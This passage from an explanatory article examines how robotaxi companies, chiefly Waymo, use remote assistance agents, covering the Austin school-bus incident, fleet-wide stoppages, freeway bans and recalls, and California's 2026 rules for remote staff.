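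Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could knock out the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, leaving the cars unable to reach an agent.

A software fault can also stop many cars at once. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road in Wuhan, China. More agents might not have helped, because a car can use advice only if it can still drive.

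### The wrong answer about a school bus

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for one and asked its remote staff whether this was "a school bus with active signals". An agent in Michigan replied "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out and children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that nobody crashed and that five other vehicles passed the bus.

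Markey's office treats the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified for factual questions like this one. A car can check a suggested path because its sensors show whether a cyclist is in the way. Checking the answer to a factual question is much harder, because the car asks when it cannot interpret the scene confidently on its own.

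The car could still ask for a second opinion. Suppose it puts the chance that the bus is loading at 70%, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. (Both figures are invented.) After one agent answers "No", the chance is still 4.5%, which is high when children may be crossing. A second "No" would reduce it to about 0.1%, while a "Yes" would return it to 70% and the car would keep waiting. Two agents looking at the same unclear picture might make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller, but asking again would delay the car by only a few seconds.

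Markey's office also asks whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection caused the error. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain it. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software after earlier incidents with school buses. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

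McNamara writes that when an agent makes a mistake, Waymo immediately suspends their certification until they have had more training. The company also measures how often agents are correct and how long they take. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme in 2025 and found that it followed the AVSC guidance on remote assistance. An audit of this kind shows that Waymo trains its staff as it says, but it does not show how many of their answers are wrong.

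### Closed roads

Waymo's cars have also driven into places where they should have stopped. In June 2026, the company recalled nearly 3,900 of them because their software failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited one incident in which three cars entered an active construction closure and another in which a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

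Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country and issued another recall over closed lanes and junctions where police direct traffic. A closed lane that the software doesn't recognise won't prompt it to ask for advice, so in at least some of these incidents the car probably should have called an agent but didn't. Better agents would have made no difference in those cases, as when the station robot misheard people with high confidence.

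### Rules for remote staff

The DMV adopted new rules for testing and commercial service on 28 April 2026 (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). They set training standards for remote staff and distinguish remote drivers, who can drive the vehicle, from remote assistants, who help in other ways. The DMV first proposed a special permit for both, but the final rules require one only for remote drivers, while assistants need a valid driving licence (law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)).

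Lighter rules for assistants make sense as far as steering is concerned. But the agent in the school-bus case was an assistant, and a single word from them was enough to send a car past boarding children. A driving licence shows that someone knows the rules of the road, but it is weaker evidence that they can tell from a screen what a distant bus is doing.

Since 1 July 2026, California has also required companies to maintain a dedicated emergency line, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The 2024 law behind this rule also lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and it requires that a remote operator be able to immobilise a car.

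The DMV's new reports on stopped vehicles should provide more information about surges. Companies must report how long a car was immobilised, whether it obstructed emergency services, and whether several of their cars stopped at once. According to California State Assembly, however, a car counts as immobilised only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that waits twenty minutes for advice and then continues by itself appears not to count. Many of the cars that stopped during the power cut might not have counted either, since they eventually completed their trips.

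The new rules also let the DMV restrict a service without closing it. In August 2023, cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, froze at intersections and blocked emergency crews in San Francisco. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. The DMV then revoked Cruise's driverless permit amid claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash, and Cruise never got the permit back. The 2026 freeway ban was much narrower and still allowed Waymo to operate on other roads.

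No federal standards cover remote assistance, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published a letter to the national road-safety regulator, NHTSA, with its report. Zoox is a partial exception because it operates under a federal exemption that permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. According to Human Progress, China once required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, but it has since loosened that rule. A fixed ratio is easy to enforce, but it doesn't reward companies for building cars that need less help. A limit on waiting times during a surge would deal more directly with what went wrong in San Francisco.

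### Whether a car that asks is autonomous

Markey argues that if remote staff help often, the cars still rely heavily on people, whatever the companies claim about autonomy. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the industry's usual scale, so they drive without human supervision within set areas and conditions. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman suggests that a car may drop to Level 2, where a person has to supervise, for the few tens of seconds when it asks for help. In his view, a person who supplies even one additional input can count as a driver.

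Waymo replies that its agents only give advice, which the car can use or reject. The car brakes and avoids collisions by itself, including while it waits for an answer. McNamara adds that the raw number of requests does not matter for judging how well the cars drive, because most requests need no answer.

Waymo is right that this isn't remote driving. Nobody could steer a car through traffic by sending it an occasional word or path, and a fleet of 3,000 cars with 70 agents must do nearly all of its driving alone. But Markey's objection concerns judgement as well as steering, and in Austin a person decided that the car could go, even though the software drove it.

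McNamara's point about raw numbers is also fair, since a car that often requests help as a precaution may be safer than one that seldom does. The share of requests in which an agent's answer changes what the car does is more useful. Markey also asked for that figure, but Waymo withheld it as confidential.
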